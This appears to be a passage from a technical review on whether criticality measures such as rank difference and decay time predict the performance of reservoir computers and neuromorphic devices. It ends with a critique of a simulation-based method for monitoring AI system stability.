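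*What Makes a Bacterial Model a Good Reservoir Computer?* (Alonso Bartolomé, Faulon and Hinaut, 2026) tested the rank difference on simulated microbes. The inputs were amounts of two sugars, and the readout classified them from the population's growth over 20 hours. Accuracy generally rose with the rank difference, but the relation varied between species. *Staphylococcus aureus* became much more accurate as its rank difference rose only from 12 to 14, while *Bacillus subtilis* needed a somewhat larger difference than most species to reach the same accuracy. The researchers concluded that these deviations limited how well the rank difference could predict performance in practice. The overall relation may also look stronger than it is, because the rank difference and accuracy both increased as the readout received more hours of data.

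Vibe and colleagues checked whether the rank difference could pick out the best network of a given design. For three of the best-performing designs on each version of the tasks, they compared the network with the highest rank difference to the most accurate one. The table shows how many percentage points each scored above the median network. The ranges cover four versions of each task, and negative numbers mean a score below the median.

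| Task and signal used by the readout | Highest rank difference | Most accurate network |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, final state | −3.6 to 9.8 | 9.8 to 25.6 |
| Parity, final state | −4.6 to 6.2 | 14.5 to 23.2 |
| Majority, sum of states | 2.6 to 7.2 | 13.2 to 18.0 |
| Parity, sum of states | 0 to 8.5 | 2.2 to 33.1 |

Choosing by rank difference was usually better than choosing at random, but it missed most of the possible improvement. The score could also be badly misleading when the design changed. On one majority task, updating the network twice for each input bit raised the rank difference from 21 to 30 but lowered accuracy from 67% to 55%. Vibe and colleagues suggest that the extra update made the states more different but erased older inputs.

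Testing devices on tasks is more reliable than a criticality reading because it measures performance directly. *Design and Analysis of a Neuromemristive Reservoir Computing Architecture for Biosignal Processing* gives the usual argument for general measures, which is that training a reservoir for each application takes time and computing power. This matters to an engineer comparing thousands of designs, but less to an inspector with a few devices, because training a linear readout takes much less computation than training a whole network, and the same recording can be used for many tasks.

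Task tests can still underestimate a device. It may do better with a different voltage, more electrodes or a more powerful readout, or on a task that the inspector did not think of. Inspectors should therefore try several settings and readouts and report the best results. Measuring information processing capacity would also help because it covers many simple functions at once and may reveal an ability that the chosen tasks missed.

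### Narrower uses

A criticality reading could be more useful for detecting faults. Suppose a network's activity normally takes 200 milliseconds to fade after a standard input, and repeated measurements vary by about 10%. If the time rises to 400 milliseconds, something has probably changed, though the connections may be only about 1% stronger.

The same measurement might warn of runaway activity before it starts, because the decay time could lengthen as a network approaches that point. A current meter can detect runaway activity only once it has begun. The warning may be less reliable in nanowires, whose conductance can jump at the threshold voltage. A network that switches between two levels of activity could also cause a false alarm, as the larger spiking chip showed. Engineers would have to investigate each change in decay time, because it could come from damaged junctions, a different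 temperature or a new input.

A criticality reading could also help engineers tune a device. The simulations by Vibe and colleagues suggest that engineers could start near the critical point and then test nearby settings on their task. The rank difference might give them a better starting point. When the readout used only the final state, choosing the number of connections with the highest average rank difference lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The experiments on the small spiking chip showed that the best setting depends on the task, so engineers should base the final choice on performance.

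Using criticality to decide which devices to test further would be riskier. Suppose inspectors can test only the fifth of devices with the highest readings, and want to find the most capable tenth. If readings and ability both follow bell curves, the share they find depends on the correlation between the two:

| Correlation between reading and ability | Share of the most capable tenth found |
|---|---|
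| 0 | 20% |
| 0.24 | about 33% |
| 0.5 | about 51% |
| 0.8 | about 80% |

If criticality readings correlated with capability at 0.24, the value one brain-scan study found for IQ, a screen that selected devices with high readings for testing would miss about two-thirds of the most capable ones. That may not matter to a manufacturer that needs only a few good devices, but it matters much more to a safety inspector, who is trying to find the most capable devices. Inspectors who used such a screen should also test a random sample of devices with low readings to estimate how many capable ones it misses.

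### Complexity thresholds in AI systems

In *Over the Edge of Chaos?*, Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of criticality from hardware to AI systems in general. They propose that an AI system could become so complex that its performance stops improving predictably and becomes unstable. In the 2026 version, Susnjak and colleagues call their method for detecting this change a "practical, validated methodology for monitoring the systemic stability of AI systems".

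The evidence comes from simulations that did not include a real AI system. Each simulated system consisted of 2, 5, 10 or 20 benchmark scores, which started at random values between 0 and 0.7 and tended to rise over time. Susnjak and colleagues used the average score as a measure of both capability and complexity. Once the average passed 0.8, the program made the scores fluctuate more strongly. They state that they chose this threshold arbitrarily.

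They then looked for the change by tracking how quickly the spread of the scores grew. In new simulations, their method detected the change within ten time steps 62.8% of the time with 2 benchmarks and 95.5% of the time with 20. This shows that the method can detect a rise in volatility that the researchers had programmed into the simulation, but not that real AI systems become unstable at a certain level of complexity.

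Average scores are also a questionable measure of complexity, because they depend on how difficult the benchmarks are. The same AI system could score above 0.8 on an easy set and far below it on a hard one. The threshold is also not a critical point in the sense used for brains and nanowire networks, because the simulation contains no network whose collective behaviour changes. Watching for unusually erratic scores could still be a sensible way to notice problems in an AI system, but it would not replace capability tests, because getting the scores already requires testing the system's abilities directly.
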